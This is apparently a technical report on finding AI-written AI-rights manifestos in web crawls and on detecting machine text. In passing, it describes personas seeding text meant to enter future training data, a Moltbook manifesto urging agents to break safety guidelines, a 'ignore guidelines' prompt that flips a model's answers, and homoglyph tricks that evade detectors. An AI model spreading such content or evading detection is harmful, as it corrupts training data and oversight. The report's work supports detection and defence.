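# Detecting AI-written claims to AI rights in web crawls and tracing them to their source models

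## What AI-written rights claims look like and what a crawl keeps of them

AI-authored self-advocacy is text, written wholly or mostly by a language model, that argues in an AI's voice for the moral status, continuity or rights of AIs. Continuity here means that a character and its memories survive the end of a chat, or that a model survives its retirement. The texts are declarations of consciousness, manifestos, open letters and bills of rights. People post them on forums, personal websites and code repositories, and AI agents (programs in which a language model acts on someone's behalf) post some too. Web crawls, the bulk copies of public pages from which developers draw training data, contain some of this material.

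The definition depends on who worded the claim and whose voice it is in. It excludes a person's own essay in favour of AI rights, a monologue that a novelist wrote for a robot, and a chatbot's neutral summary of the debate. It doesn't matter whether the claim is sincere or true, or who first had the idea. Applying the definition to a real page is harder, because the page may show a human account name and an AI's signature but no record of how the text was written.

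### The Reddit posts of 2025

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong essay from September 2025, gives the most detailed description of such posts. Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts, looking for people who posted on behalf of a persona, meaning a named character with its own manner that a model keeps up through prompting, memory or a configuration file. These users typically reported that their chatbot had "awakened". The chatbot was usually ChatGPT 4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, and suspects that OpenAI's 27 March update to the model caused the rise.

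A typical account began with a short preamble by the person, followed by a long manifesto in the persona's voice. The pair called themselves a "dyad" and signed with both names, often beside a row of emoji or alchemical symbols. Over the following weeks, the person posted less about their earlier interests and more model-written text. In some cases, the person eventually stopped writing or signing anything. Some users pasted replies back and forth so that two personas could converse. One such exchange was in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits that people can't easily read.

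CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a shorter version that Lopez published in March 2026, reports that the pair went on to some larger project in about 30% of cases. Some spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in a stranger's chatbot. Others compiled "spores", files that define one persona closely enough to restore it later or on another model. Others campaigned for AI rights. One "AI Bill of Rights" posted to Reddit lists ten rights: existence, autonomy, non-servitude, communication, memory and continuity, learning and growth, compassionate treatment, refusal and silence, sanctuary, and legal and ethical protection. These texts emphasize memory and continuity most, and describe the blank start of each new chat as an "Ache".

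"Spiralism" is a quasi-religious vocabulary of spirals, recursion and flame. Lopez reports that many of the manifestos promoting it were explicitly meant to enter the training data of the next generation of models. These manifestos overlap with the rights texts but are not the same thing. Lopez recommended that AI companies remove Spiralist content from future training data, which would require a way to find it.

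All of this is one observer's reading of Reddit accounts. In the comments under the essay, Lopez gave the number of recorded cases as 115, guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands, and admitted to not being very organised about data collection. Lopez judged by eye that a model had written most of the text, and traced the personas to ChatGPT 4o partly on circumstantial evidence. The essay is therefore a poor basis for estimating how common the posts are, though it describes their forms well. The idea was not wholly new in 2025. One commenter traced it to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and to LaMDA, the Google model that the engineer Blake Lemoine believed to be sentient. Lopez claimed only that the life-cycle of awakening, joint account and project was new.

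Readers also disputed the word "parasitic" because they thought it prejudged what the personas are and what their users are doing. The commenter nostalgebraist argued that someone who believes a persona is a sentient being in trouble, and posts on its behalf, is offering something like humanitarian aid. The altruism might be misguided, but it is voluntary, which is not usually true of hosting a parasite. Nostalgebraist compared the essay to an account of Christianity that treats scripture as infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe. Lopez replied that consent does not settle the matter, since an ant with a fungal infection might feel happy too, and that the label applied only where a persona had done tangible harm. But Lopez had left out the details of users' false beliefs, partly to spare them hostile attention, so readers could not check how common the harm was. The dispute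 also matters for tracing, because calling a persona a parasite suggests that the claim began with the persona and not the person, and there is seldom enough evidence in a finished post to tell.

A second body of material comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Meta bought it within weeks, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on the forum.

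### Four kinds of authorship

"Written by an AI" can refer to the ideas in a text or to its prose. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Triospect*, call these content and expression. Content is what a text conveys: its events, propositions and viewpoints, and the relations among them. Expression is how the text conveys it, through grammar, choice of words, order and style. In an earlier paper Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, crossed the two and arrived at four kinds of authorship. Applied to rights claims, they look like this:

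| | Human prose | AI prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ideas** | A person writes a speech for an imagined AI | A person lists arguments and a model turns them into a first-person speech |
| **AI ideas** | A person retells a chatbot's argument in their own words | A model answers an open question with a plea for rights |

Only the right-hand column counts as AI-authored self-advocacy.

A claim can move between categories in this table as people edit and retell it. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot what it would want people to know about it, and the model returns 400 words asking that no company delete a persona without keeping a copy. Both the ideas and the prose come from the model. The user cuts two sentences, fixes a typing error and posts the result, which is still AI prose for nearly all purposes. A reader then retells the argument from memory on her blog. Her version has AI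 ideas in human prose, so it no longer meets the definition, although it derives from a text that did. Next she asks a different company's model to polish her post and put it back into the first person. The prose is AI prose again, but the source model (the model that produced the wording) is now the second one, and the wording may contain no trace of the first.

Suppose the user had instead given the model his own argument, for example that deleting a persona is like burning the only copy of a diary, and asked it to turn that into a speech. The post would then have had human ideas in AI prose, but readers might have seen much the same 400 words.

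Bao and colleagues built a set of test texts around the scheme, but the way they built it limits what it can show about cases like these. They collected student essays, introductions to scientific papers, stories and news articles, had models polish or reorganise some of them, and had models write new texts from the same titles or prompts. To obtain AI ideas in human prose, they "humanized" the new texts using human editors, commercial tools, and models instructed to vary their wording or mimic a human sample. Much of the "human" prose in that group was therefore written by machines, unlike a blogger's retelling. The scheme also counts a text as wholly AI-generated when a person supplied only the title. That seems fair for a school essay, but the title of a rights claim may already contain its thesis, as when a user types "explain why you deserve legal protection". Bao and colleagues acknowledge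 that the categories become hard to apply when people and models take turns on a text, as they often do.

### What Common Crawl stores

Common Crawl is a nonprofit organisation that copies a large sample of the public web roughly once a month and gives the copies away. Its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes the formats in which it publishes each crawl. WARC files hold the HTML that the web server sent, along with the crawler's request and the technical headers of the reply. WAT files hold metadata computed from the WARC files, such as the page title, the links and the meta tags (descriptive fields in the code that a visitor does not see). WET files hold only the body text. The crawler cut pages off at 1 MiB until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 MiB since, so an unusually long chat log could still lose its end.

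Many language tasks need only text, so the small, convenient WET files are the natural place to search for rights claims. They keep the words of a manifesto, and should also keep its emoji and alchemical signs, because those are text characters too. They lose bold and italic type. A commenter on Lopez's essay who had gone through such an episode named heavy use of both as a mark of the personas' output. WET files also lose any manifesto posted as an image. They drop the targets of links, including any link to the persona's repository or to its operator, the person who sets up, prompts or runs the AI. They also drop any label or authorship tag that is in the page's code but not in its visible text.

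Publication dates are often missing too. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used both the WARC and the WET record for every page. It ran a detector on the WET text and searched the HTML in the WARC record for a publication date, but found one on only 10% to 15% of pages. The date in a WET record is the date of the crawl, and a post may be months or years older.

Extraction also mixes site navigation with the page's main text. The sample WET record in Common Crawl's *Get Started*, a Wikipedia page about Saturn, begins with "Jump to content", "Main menu" and a list of navigation links before the article starts. On a forum page, a human preamble, a model-written manifesto, strangers' replies and the site's menus can run together, with no markup left to show where one author stops and the next begins. A test that gives the whole text one score will mix them.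 Researchers can recover the lost markup if the WET record's header survives, because it contains the page's address and the identifier of the WARC record the text came from. They can't recover it this way if they have only the bare text, as in a training set that dropped the headers.

Some pages never enter the crawl. In June 2024 Reddit announced that it would block unknown bots and change its robots.txt, the file in which a site tells crawlers what they may fetch, as Cyprus Mail's *Reddit to update web standard to block automated website scraping* (2024) reported. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that from about 25 June the file barred every crawler from the entire site. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so its snapshots should contain few of the 2025 Reddit posts that Lopez read, at least from Reddit's own pages. Pew Research Center cautions that sites requiring a login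 are also likely to be under-represented. That probably excludes most of the Discord servers where the same users gathered. The crawl is more likely to contain rights claims from personal websites, newsletters, code repositories and pages that quote the Reddit posts. Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot holds about 266,000 page captures from the newsletter platform Substack and about 249,000 from GitHub, which shows that the crawler reaches both sites but not how many rights claims it found there.

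### Machine wording, source model and prompter

Someone who finds a rights claim in a crawl would need separate evidence to establish whether an AI model wrote the wording, which model it was, and who prompted the claim.

A detector, a program or prompted model that judges from the text alone, looks for statistical features typical of machine prose. Some developers also plant a watermark, a deliberate pattern in the model's word choices. An investigator who wants to name the source model has to compare the text with known output from many candidate models or obtain the provider's records. The persona's name is a weak clue, because Lopez found users carrying personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models, so the same name can appear on text from different models. Shared vocabulary is not much better, since a seed prompt can put the same words about spirals and flames into the output of several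 models.

The wording of a claim rarely shows who prompted it. The chat log would show this, and the agent's configuration file or the operator's own account might. TechRadar cites reporting by CNBC that people appeared to direct each interaction on Moltbook and that whoever wrote the prompt shaped the content, though the posts looked spontaneous to many visitors. Four days after Moltbook's launch, journalists revealed that a misconfigured database had exposed 1.5 million of the agents' access keys. Anyone could have used these keys to post as any agent, so an agent's name above a post did not prove that the agent had written it. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show how a claim was prompted, because a model's wording can be the same whether the operator asked for a plea for rights or asked an open question.

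### Measuring errors

Four quantities describe how well a test for machine-written text works. The true-positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. The base rate is the share of all texts examined that are machine-written. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written.

Suppose a researcher pulls 10,000 posts about AI rights from a crawl. Models wrote 100 of them and people wrote 9,900, so the base rate is 1%. The detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 machine-written posts and 99 of the 9,900 human ones. Of the 189 flagged posts only 90 are machine-written, a precision of about 48%. In general, with *b* for the base rate:

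precision = (true-positive rate × *b*) / (true-positive rate × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*))

If models had written half of the 10,000 posts, the same detector would flag 4,500 machine-written posts and 50 human ones, so its precision would be about 99%. A published accuracy figure therefore means little for a crawl without an estimate of how common machine-written text is in the part under study.

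The 1% false-positive rate in the example is realistic for at least one tool. Pew Research Center ran an open detector from the company Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls. The detector flagged around 1% of pages in the crawls that predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when there was little machine-written prose to find. Pangram's commercial model flagged far fewer. The false-positive rate could well be higher on posts about AI consciousness than on these ordinary web pages, because people who write about the subject may borrow phrasing from chatbots or quote them at length.

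## Finding first-person rights claims among billions of pages

An AI-text detector classifies pages by how they are written, not by subject, so running one on a whole crawl would flag recipes, product descriptions and news summaries along with any manifesto. Researchers looking for rights claims therefore have to select pages by subject and speaker before testing who wrote them. The selection must be fast enough for billions of pages and precise enough that the few real cases aren't lost among false hits. No single method is both, so a workable search runs in stages, each slower and more precise than the last.

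### Keywords, embeddings and a model as judge

The search begins with a program that scans the extracted text of every page and passes on any page containing a listed word or symbol. This takes very little computation per page, but it misses claims that use none of the listed terms or are in a language the list doesn't cover, and later stages can't recover them.

A topic classifier then turns each remaining page into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The researcher either keeps the pages nearest to a set of known rights claims or trains a classifier on labelled examples. "Please don't erase me" and "I ask for continuity" share no words, but their embeddings should be close. The classifier is weak at distinguishing voice. It will tend to pass both a philosopher's essay in favour of AI rights and an AI's plea for them, because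 they have much the same subject.

Long pages are also hard to search because an embedding model may read only the beginning. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the agent forum Moltbook, used a model that reads at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). On a Reddit-style page, menus and a human preamble could fill that limit before the manifesto starts. Researchers can split pages into passages and embed each one, but every extra passage adds another chance of a false match. If a page has ten passages and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance for the page is about 1%.

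Finally, a language model reads the surviving passages and answers narrower questions. Is the speaker presented as an AI? Does the speaker argue for the status, continuity or rights of AIs? Does the page's author adopt these words or quote them? The model also needs the surrounding text, since a chapter heading may be the only sign that the speaker is a character in a novel. It will still miss irony and any framing that appears on another page.

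Dube and colleagues give some idea of how consistent such judgements are. They used a prompt to sort topics by whether they concerned AIs themselves, people, relations between the two, or outside matters, then sorted them again with a reworded prompt. The labels agreed 89.8% of the time. This doesn't prove that the labels were accurate, and deciding whether an AI is speaking for itself or being quoted is probably harder than sorting topics.

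### What the obvious cues catch

The natural search phrase "as an AI" mostly finds the opposite of a rights claim. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) counts the longer string "as an AI language model" in several training corpora. The string never occurs in the Pile, a corpus from 2020. In Dolma v1.7, a later corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, a total of about 730. In the example dialogues that developers used to train the OLMo 2 assistant, it occurs about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens.

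The model learned to deny being conscious from those dialogues. When asked whether it was conscious, the finished assistant denied it in 23 of 25 samples, typically beginning with that same phrase. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it affirmed consciousness in 19 of 25 samples, with replies such as "Yes, I am conscious". A search for the stock phrase would find the denials but could easily miss the affirmations. Šekrst tested small models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the proportions may not carry over to commercial chatbots. The wording of the denials does seem widespread. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, describes "As an AI, I don't have feelings or consciousness" as typical of what developers train models to produce.

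The vocabulary of the Reddit personas is more distinctive, at least in combination. "Spiral", "recursion" and "flame" are ordinary words on pages about galaxies, programming and candles, but they are a much better sign of a persona when they appear together on a page that talks about awakening. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez calls alchemical triangles "a good tell" for this sort of persona. One of them, the sign for fire, stands for the persona's self-awareness, and the human partner often has the title "Flamebearer". Alchemical symbols have their own range in Unicode, the standard that numbers text characters, so a program can search for all of them at once. False hits would include pages on alchemy and character tables for fonts.

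Sign-offs could also help a researcher see where the model's text starts and stops on a page that has lost its layout, because personas often pair them with a call-sign at the start of a message. Lopez suspects that this habit arose partly because users needed to see which part of a reply to copy and paste.

All these cues come from one subculture that Lopez found mostly on Reddit, and Lopez did not measure how often they occur elsewhere. A search built on them will find more of that subculture and miss claims in plain prose, which may make most AI rights claims look mystical. For example, an agent called Tom, whose case opens Lewis (2026), *Autoreflection*, protested on a blog after Wikipedia blocked it from editing. Tom argued that the site's policies assume a person who has standing and "persists across sessions", and added, "I don't fit the model cleanly." The quoted passages contain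 no spirals, no symbols and no "as an AI", and their main terms (policies, standing, accountability) could appear in any post about a dispute with a website.

Training may push some claims further from the expected words. DeTure found that models that tend to deny consciousness still drifted towards themes such as erasure and liminal spaces, while avoiding the word "consciousness". Much of that writing probably doesn't argue for anything, so it would fall outside the definition. But a model with the same habits could write a plea against deletion without using any term on a typical keyword list.

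Widening the list of search terms also brings in more irrelevant pages. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of public discourse about AI, collected newspaper articles and tweets that contained at least one of a set of terms including "bot", "chatbot" and "big data", with no filter for topic or viewpoint. Such a broad set suits a survey of opinion, but in a search for rights claims it would return a large part of everything written about technology. Even the phrase "AI Bill of Rights" is ambiguous, since the White House used it in 2022 for a document about protecting people from automated systems.

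### Texts that look like rights claims

Fiction with an AI narrator is the most obvious source of confusion. Šekrst's experiments give indirect evidence of how much of it a crawl may contain. She sampled text from the OLMo 2 base model, which had been trained on collected text but not yet on assistant dialogues. Of the 765 continuations written in an AI's voice, 74% came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot, one of the five kinds of prompt she used. When the prompt was a question, 0.8% of continuations were in an AI's voice. The story prompts made that voice more likely, so these results don't measure the corpus directly. They are consistent with the idea that most AI-voiced text in a crawl is people describing machines that talk about themselves.

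Role play is harder to classify. Lewis set up a character on Butterflies, a social app for AI characters, and asked it to apply existentialism to itself. Within hours it had drifted into playing a malevolent AI bent on destroying cities. If it had pleaded for its rights instead, the plea would have counted as AI-written self-advocacy, but the same lines typed by a human player would not have. The judging model should therefore label role play and pass it on, so that later tests can determine who wrote it.

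Articles that quote chatbot transcripts mix human and AI writing. For example, an article might reprint the conversations Blake Lemoine released in 2022, in which Google's LaMDA described a deep fear of being switched off. It makes sense to extract the AI-written passage, store it with its page, and count it once however many sites repeat it.

Scholarly works, including those in this section, cause the same difficulty. Lewis quotes Tom at length, Šekrst prints a model's claim to be conscious, and Lopez's essay reproduces a whole table of alchemical symbols. A keyword search would return all of them. A judging model could reject them if it received the surrounding citations and commentary, but probably not if it received only the quotation.

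People also write in an AI's voice as satire, as a thought experiment or on behalf of a chatbot they care about. These texts can match a model's exactly in subject and grammar, so selecting pages by topic can't remove them and shouldn't be designed to.

### A blocklist for discourse about AI

Some developers have already searched training data for writing about AI, but for a different purpose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave worse after training on text about badly behaved AIs. They trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. On one set of test scenarios, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text.

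Tice and colleagues filter documents with a list of 685 terms in nine categories. The filter flags any document that contains one of 221 terms, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000, company names such as OpenAI, and technical words such as "LLM" and "transformer". It also flags any document that contains both one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and one of 336 words from the other categories, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction". "Consciousness" is among these 336, so any page that mentions both AI and consciousness matches. The list should therefore catch many explicit rights claims, although Tice and colleagues did not design it for that purpose.

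Tice and colleagues checked their list on 529 documents that they had labelled by hand. They wanted it to catch all 230 documents that showed AIs or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. Because it was designed to catch all 230 documents, its perfect recall on them doesn't show how well it would do on new ones. They gave no precision figure, and said that they put recall first and that the method was probably unsuitable for production use. The flagged documents included a news report about a public meeting on military AI ethics.

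Such a list would leave far too many pages if used as the first stage of a search for rights claims. Flagging 9.3% of one billion pages would leave 93 million. Tice and colleagues suggest multi-stage filters and fine-tuned language models as more precise alternatives, but they tested neither. Their categories also don't distinguish an AI speaking for itself from a journalist writing about AI.

### The arithmetic of a rare topic

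The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that one billion pages contain 50,000 true cases, which is one page in 20,000. The keyword search and topic classifier together have a recall (the share of true cases they keep) of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Here a false positive is any page that isn't a first-person rights claim, whoever wrote it. The two stages return 45,000 true cases and about one million false hits:

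45,000 / (45,000 + 999,950) ≈ 4.3%

About 24 of every 25 pages the classifier returns are false positives, even though it rejects 99.9% of irrelevant pages. Lowering the threshold to recover the 5,000 cases it misses would increase the share of false positives.

The judging model now has about a million pages to read instead of a billion, so running it is affordable. The table shows the results at different false-positive rates, assuming the model keeps 90% of the true cases that reach it, or 40,500.

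| Judge's false-positive rate | False hits left | Final precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100,000 | 29% |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 45% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 80% |
| 0.45% | about 4,500 | 90% |

To reach 90% precision, the judge can wrongly accept only about one in 220 false hits. Researchers have to measure that rate on pages that survived the earlier stages, which are disproportionately robot stories, interviews with chatbots and essays on machine consciousness. Testing on random web pages would make the rate look too low, because they include pages that are easy to reject, such as recipes.

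Recall is even harder to check. In this example, the first two stages discard 5,000 true cases among nearly a billion other pages, about one in 200,000, which is too few to find enough of them by reading a random sample. A researcher can instead plant known claims in the input and count how many come through. The result holds only for the kinds of claim planted, so the set should include sober essays like Tom's as well as manifestos. Any count of rights claims in a crawl then needs correcting for both false positives and missed claims.

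### Moltbook as a source of examples

A classifier needs many labelled examples, and Moltbook is an obvious place to look for them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, grouped the titles of English posts by meaning, named the groups by hand, and found that consciousness and identity was the largest of six themes. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, sorted posts into safety-related categories and also counted particular words. Their figures differ widely from those of Li and colleagues and of Dube and colleagues, largely because each team counted something different.

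| Study | Posts examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 | Posts on "consciousness & agency" | 12.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 | Posts using terms such as "consciousness" or "autonomy" | 29.2% |
| Dube and colleagues | 289,658 in English | Posts on topics about AIs' own identity, abilities or experiences | 21.3% |
| Dube and colleagues | 300, coded by hand | Self-expressive posts | 28.0% |
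| Li and colleagues | 106,136 in English | Posts on consciousness and identity | 30.9% |

None of these figures measures the share of rights claims. Li and colleagues' theme, for example, includes an agent that describes losing its memory between sessions, whether or not it asks for anything.

The posts are short, with a median of 69 words across all themes, and those on consciousness are mostly neutral in tone. Many concern memory files and restarts. One agent wrote, "Every morning I wake up with no memories". In other posts, agents declare independence from the people who set them up. Lewis closely read posts by three agents and found that they borrowed from Islamic hadith scholarship and the Ship of Theseus puzzle to discuss how to authenticate memories and stay the same agent over time. One manifesto, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", reached a score of 719,000. Zhang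 and colleagues classed it as a social-engineering attack because it encouraged other agents to break their safety guidelines.

Moltbook is useful for training because it offers first-person AI writing in far more registers than the Reddit manifestos, and Dube and colleagues have released their data under an open licence. Someone would still have to label the rights claims by hand, since the existing categories are too broad. The labeller should also remove duplicates and keep related accounts together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents, and one operation posted an identical message 2,411 times under 136 names. Dube and colleagues concluded that identity files and instructions largely determine what agents post, so thousands of posts may come from far fewer templates.

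Moltbook is a poor test set for a classifier meant to search a web crawl. Its posts are full of lobster jokes and references to memory files, which a classifier could learn as shortcuts. It also has few of the novels, news reports and academic papers that cause false hits elsewhere, and true cases are far more common than in a crawl. If 20% of posts were true cases, the classifier in the example above would have a precision of 99.6% on Moltbook, compared with about 4% on the billion pages.

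## How detectors tell machine text from human text

The search described above finds passages in which an AI appears to claim rights. Some are satire, fiction or posts that people wrote on a chatbot's behalf, so the next step is to determine whether a person or a machine wrote each passage. A detector can score how predictable each word is, apply a classifier trained on labelled human and machine texts, or ask a general-purpose language model. The detector tests below used essays, news, reviews, fiction and ordinary web pages, not rights claims.

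### Scores based on predictability

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. When a model writes, it mostly picks tokens with high probabilities, while people more often pick tokens that the model rates as unlikely. A detector can therefore run a text through its own language model and look up the probability of each token. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal, which is about 0.5 for a probability of 60% and 2.3 for 10%.

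Low surprisal alone is a poor test, because some passages are predictable whoever writes them. After "the United States of", nearly everyone writes "America". Fast-DetectGPT, which Guangsheng Bao and others published in 2024, corrects for this by comparing the text with what the scoring model would have expected at the same points:

score = (log *p*(*x*) − μ) / σ

Here log *p*(*x*) is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens in text *x*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that sum would have if the model randomly redrew each token from its predictions, given the original tokens before it. A high score means the tokens are more probable than random draws would be, which suggests that a machine wrote the text.

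Suppose that at every step the model gives three candidate words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The average surprisal of a randomly drawn word is 0.90, and the total for ten words averages 8.98, with a standard deviation of 1.78. A text that uses the most likely word eight times and the second most likely twice has a total surprisal of 6.49 and a score of (8.98 − 6.49) / 1.78, or 1.4. A text that uses the three words four, three and three times has a total of 12.56 and a score of −2.0.

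Binoculars, also from 2024, uses two related models, an "observer" and a "performer". Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, give the formula as it stands in the released code:

*B* = (average surprisal of the text under the performer) / (average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions)

The cross-entropy is the performer's average surprisal, weighted by the probability that the observer gives each word. If the observer gives three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the performer's surprisals for them are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, the cross-entropy is 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 2.30, or 1.08. The first text has a ratio of 0.65 / 1.08 = 0.60, and the second has a ratio of 1.26 / 1.08 = 1.17. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The ratios of real texts differ much less than these two, and Cui and colleagues used a cut-off near 0.80.

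Neither method has access to the prompt. If a user's prompt repeats words like "spiral" and "flame", the model writing the reply becomes more likely to use them, but the detector's models may still give them low probability, which makes the reply look more human. The denominator in Binoculars should offset part of this effect, since the cross-entropy also rises where the two models' predictions are uncertain. Conversely, a bill of rights for AIs written by a person may get a machine-like score if it uses stock legal phrases, because they are predictable.

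### False positives on different kinds of web text

A detection threshold can give a low false-positive rate overall but a high one for a particular kind of writing. Cui and colleagues tested for this with RAID, a 2024 benchmark of human and machine texts in eight categories: abstracts, book summaries, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of 3,000 human texts, then ran the detector on 7,521 other human texts. A detector passed only if the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate was at most 1% in every category.

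The detector NormDetect first cleans the text, then combines the Binoculars score with the output of a small classifier specific to the text's category. The classifier uses eight statistics, including how much surprisal varies from token to token. The 600 machine texts in the test came from eleven models, and most had been deliberately altered, with changes ranging from misspellings to paraphrase.

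| Detector | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged, of 7,521 | Highest upper limit in any category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 41.3% | 7 | 0.91% |
| Binoculars on cleaned text | 50.5% | 7 | 0.91% |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 | 0.91% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 | 1.44% |
| DeBERTa-v3, a trained classifier | 82.8% | 7 | 1.20% |

Of the detectors that passed, NormDetect caught the most machine texts, but it still missed almost half. DeBERTa-v3 failed, although it caught far more machine texts and flagged one fewer human text. Two false flags among the 521 human reviews would produce its limit of 1.20%. Such a small number of errors is weak evidence that the classifier is unsafe, but it shows that a researcher needs many human texts before making a claim about any one genre.

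The cleaning step replaces homoglyphs, which are look-alike letters such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", and deletes invisible characters such as zero-width spaces. Both split familiar words into rare fragments, which raises the surprisal of machine text into the human range. Binoculars caught 75.5% of unaltered machine texts, but only 4.2% of those with homoglyphs and 2.0% of those with zero-width spaces. Cleaning raised these figures to 56.3% and 62.0%, with no extra false positives. Each figure is based on only about 50 texts, but the drop is too large to be chance. Emoji and alchemical signs in persona posts might also produce rare fragments, and the cleaning step is not designed to remove them.

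Two features of NormDetect limit its use on a crawl. It requires the category of each text, which a forum operator knows but crawl records don't include, and none of its eight categories resembles a manifesto. It also depends heavily on the choice of scoring models, and newer models aren't necessarily better. Binoculars caught 50.5% of the cleaned machine texts with two 7-billion-parameter Falcon models, but 1.3% with a pair of newer Gemma models. With the Gemma pair, NormDetect's selection rule gave the Binoculars score no weight. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. At 0.35 seconds per text, the million pages left after the first two search stages in the earlier example would take about four days on one data-centre GPU.

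### Pangram and EditLens

A trained classifier learns from examples which features distinguish machine text from human text. Pangram Labs makes the best-known commercial one, and its *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) describes a training method called hard negative mining. After initial training, the company runs the classifier on a large collection of human writing and picks out the texts that the classifier wrongly flags as machine-written. A language model then writes a counterpart to each, on the same topic and of similar length. Both texts go into the next round of training, so the classifier has to rely on differences in wording rather than topic. A company could use the same method to try to reduce errors on claims to AI rights, if it could find enough human-written ones.

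Later versions also try to measure how much of a text's wording comes from AI. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.1*, attribute this ability to EditLens, a method that Pangram Labs has also released as an open model. The training data for EditLens include human texts and versions of them that a language model has edited. A similarity measure scores how much each edited version differs from its original, and the model learns to estimate that score from the edited version alone. A score of 0 means that the text appears wholly human, and 1 means that it appears wholly machine-written. A score of 0.3 suggests light to moderate AI editing, not a 30% chance that a machine wrote the text. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer must choose a cut-off.

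Pangram divides a long text into windows and gives each one a label, an AI-assistance score and a confidence level. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used these labels to calculate the share of each book's windows that weren't labeled wholly human. Labeling windows separately would also suit a forum page where a short human preamble comes before a long AI-written manifesto, since a single score for the page wouldn't distinguish the two.

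Outside tests of Pangram are mostly favourable. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), BFI's summary of an audit by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago, reports that Pangram's error rates were near zero and that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared Pangram 4 with an open detector on 20,100 pages from early web crawls, when machine text should have been rare. Pangram flagged 2 pages as machine-written, and the open detector flagged 1,593 (about 8%).

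Pangram seems to miss more machine text on the live web than in benchmarks. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) ran it on 105 articles from websites that earlier reporting had identified as producers of low-quality AI content. If AI wrote every article, Pangram missed 31.4% of them and its competitor GPTZero missed about 30.4%. The study couldn't rule out that people wrote some of the articles, so the true miss rates could be much lower. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that benchmark figures hold for live web pages.

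### Asking a frontier model

Until recently, asking a chatbot whether a text was machine-written gave unreliable answers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues found that this had changed in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026). They gave each model a single document and a fixed prompt, with no examples, reference texts or web access (a zero-shot set-up). Each model had to list the text's main features with a quotation for each, weigh them, name the deciding factors, and estimate what share of the prose came from AI, from 0 to 1. An estimate of at least 0.5 counted as a verdict of AI. Each model also had to estimate separately who came up with the ideas.

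The full test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction, academic papers and web pages. When a text's ideas and prose were both human or both AI, the best prompted models did as well as Pangram.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Pangram 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly AI texts detected | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| False positives among 9,687 English human texts | 1 | 0 |

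Zero errors in 9,687 texts is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as about 0.03%. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − *r*)^9,687, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/9,687. For Gemini 4 Carbon, with one error, the corresponding limit is about 0.05%.

Rates this low would make a large difference in the first section's example, where 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written. A detector that caught 97% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 0.03% of human ones would flag 97 machine-written posts and about 3 human ones, a precision of 97%. If its false-positive rate were 8%, like the open detector's on early crawl pages, it would wrongly flag about 790 human posts. Even at 0.03%, a billion human pages would produce 300,000 false flags, which is another reason to select pages by subject first.

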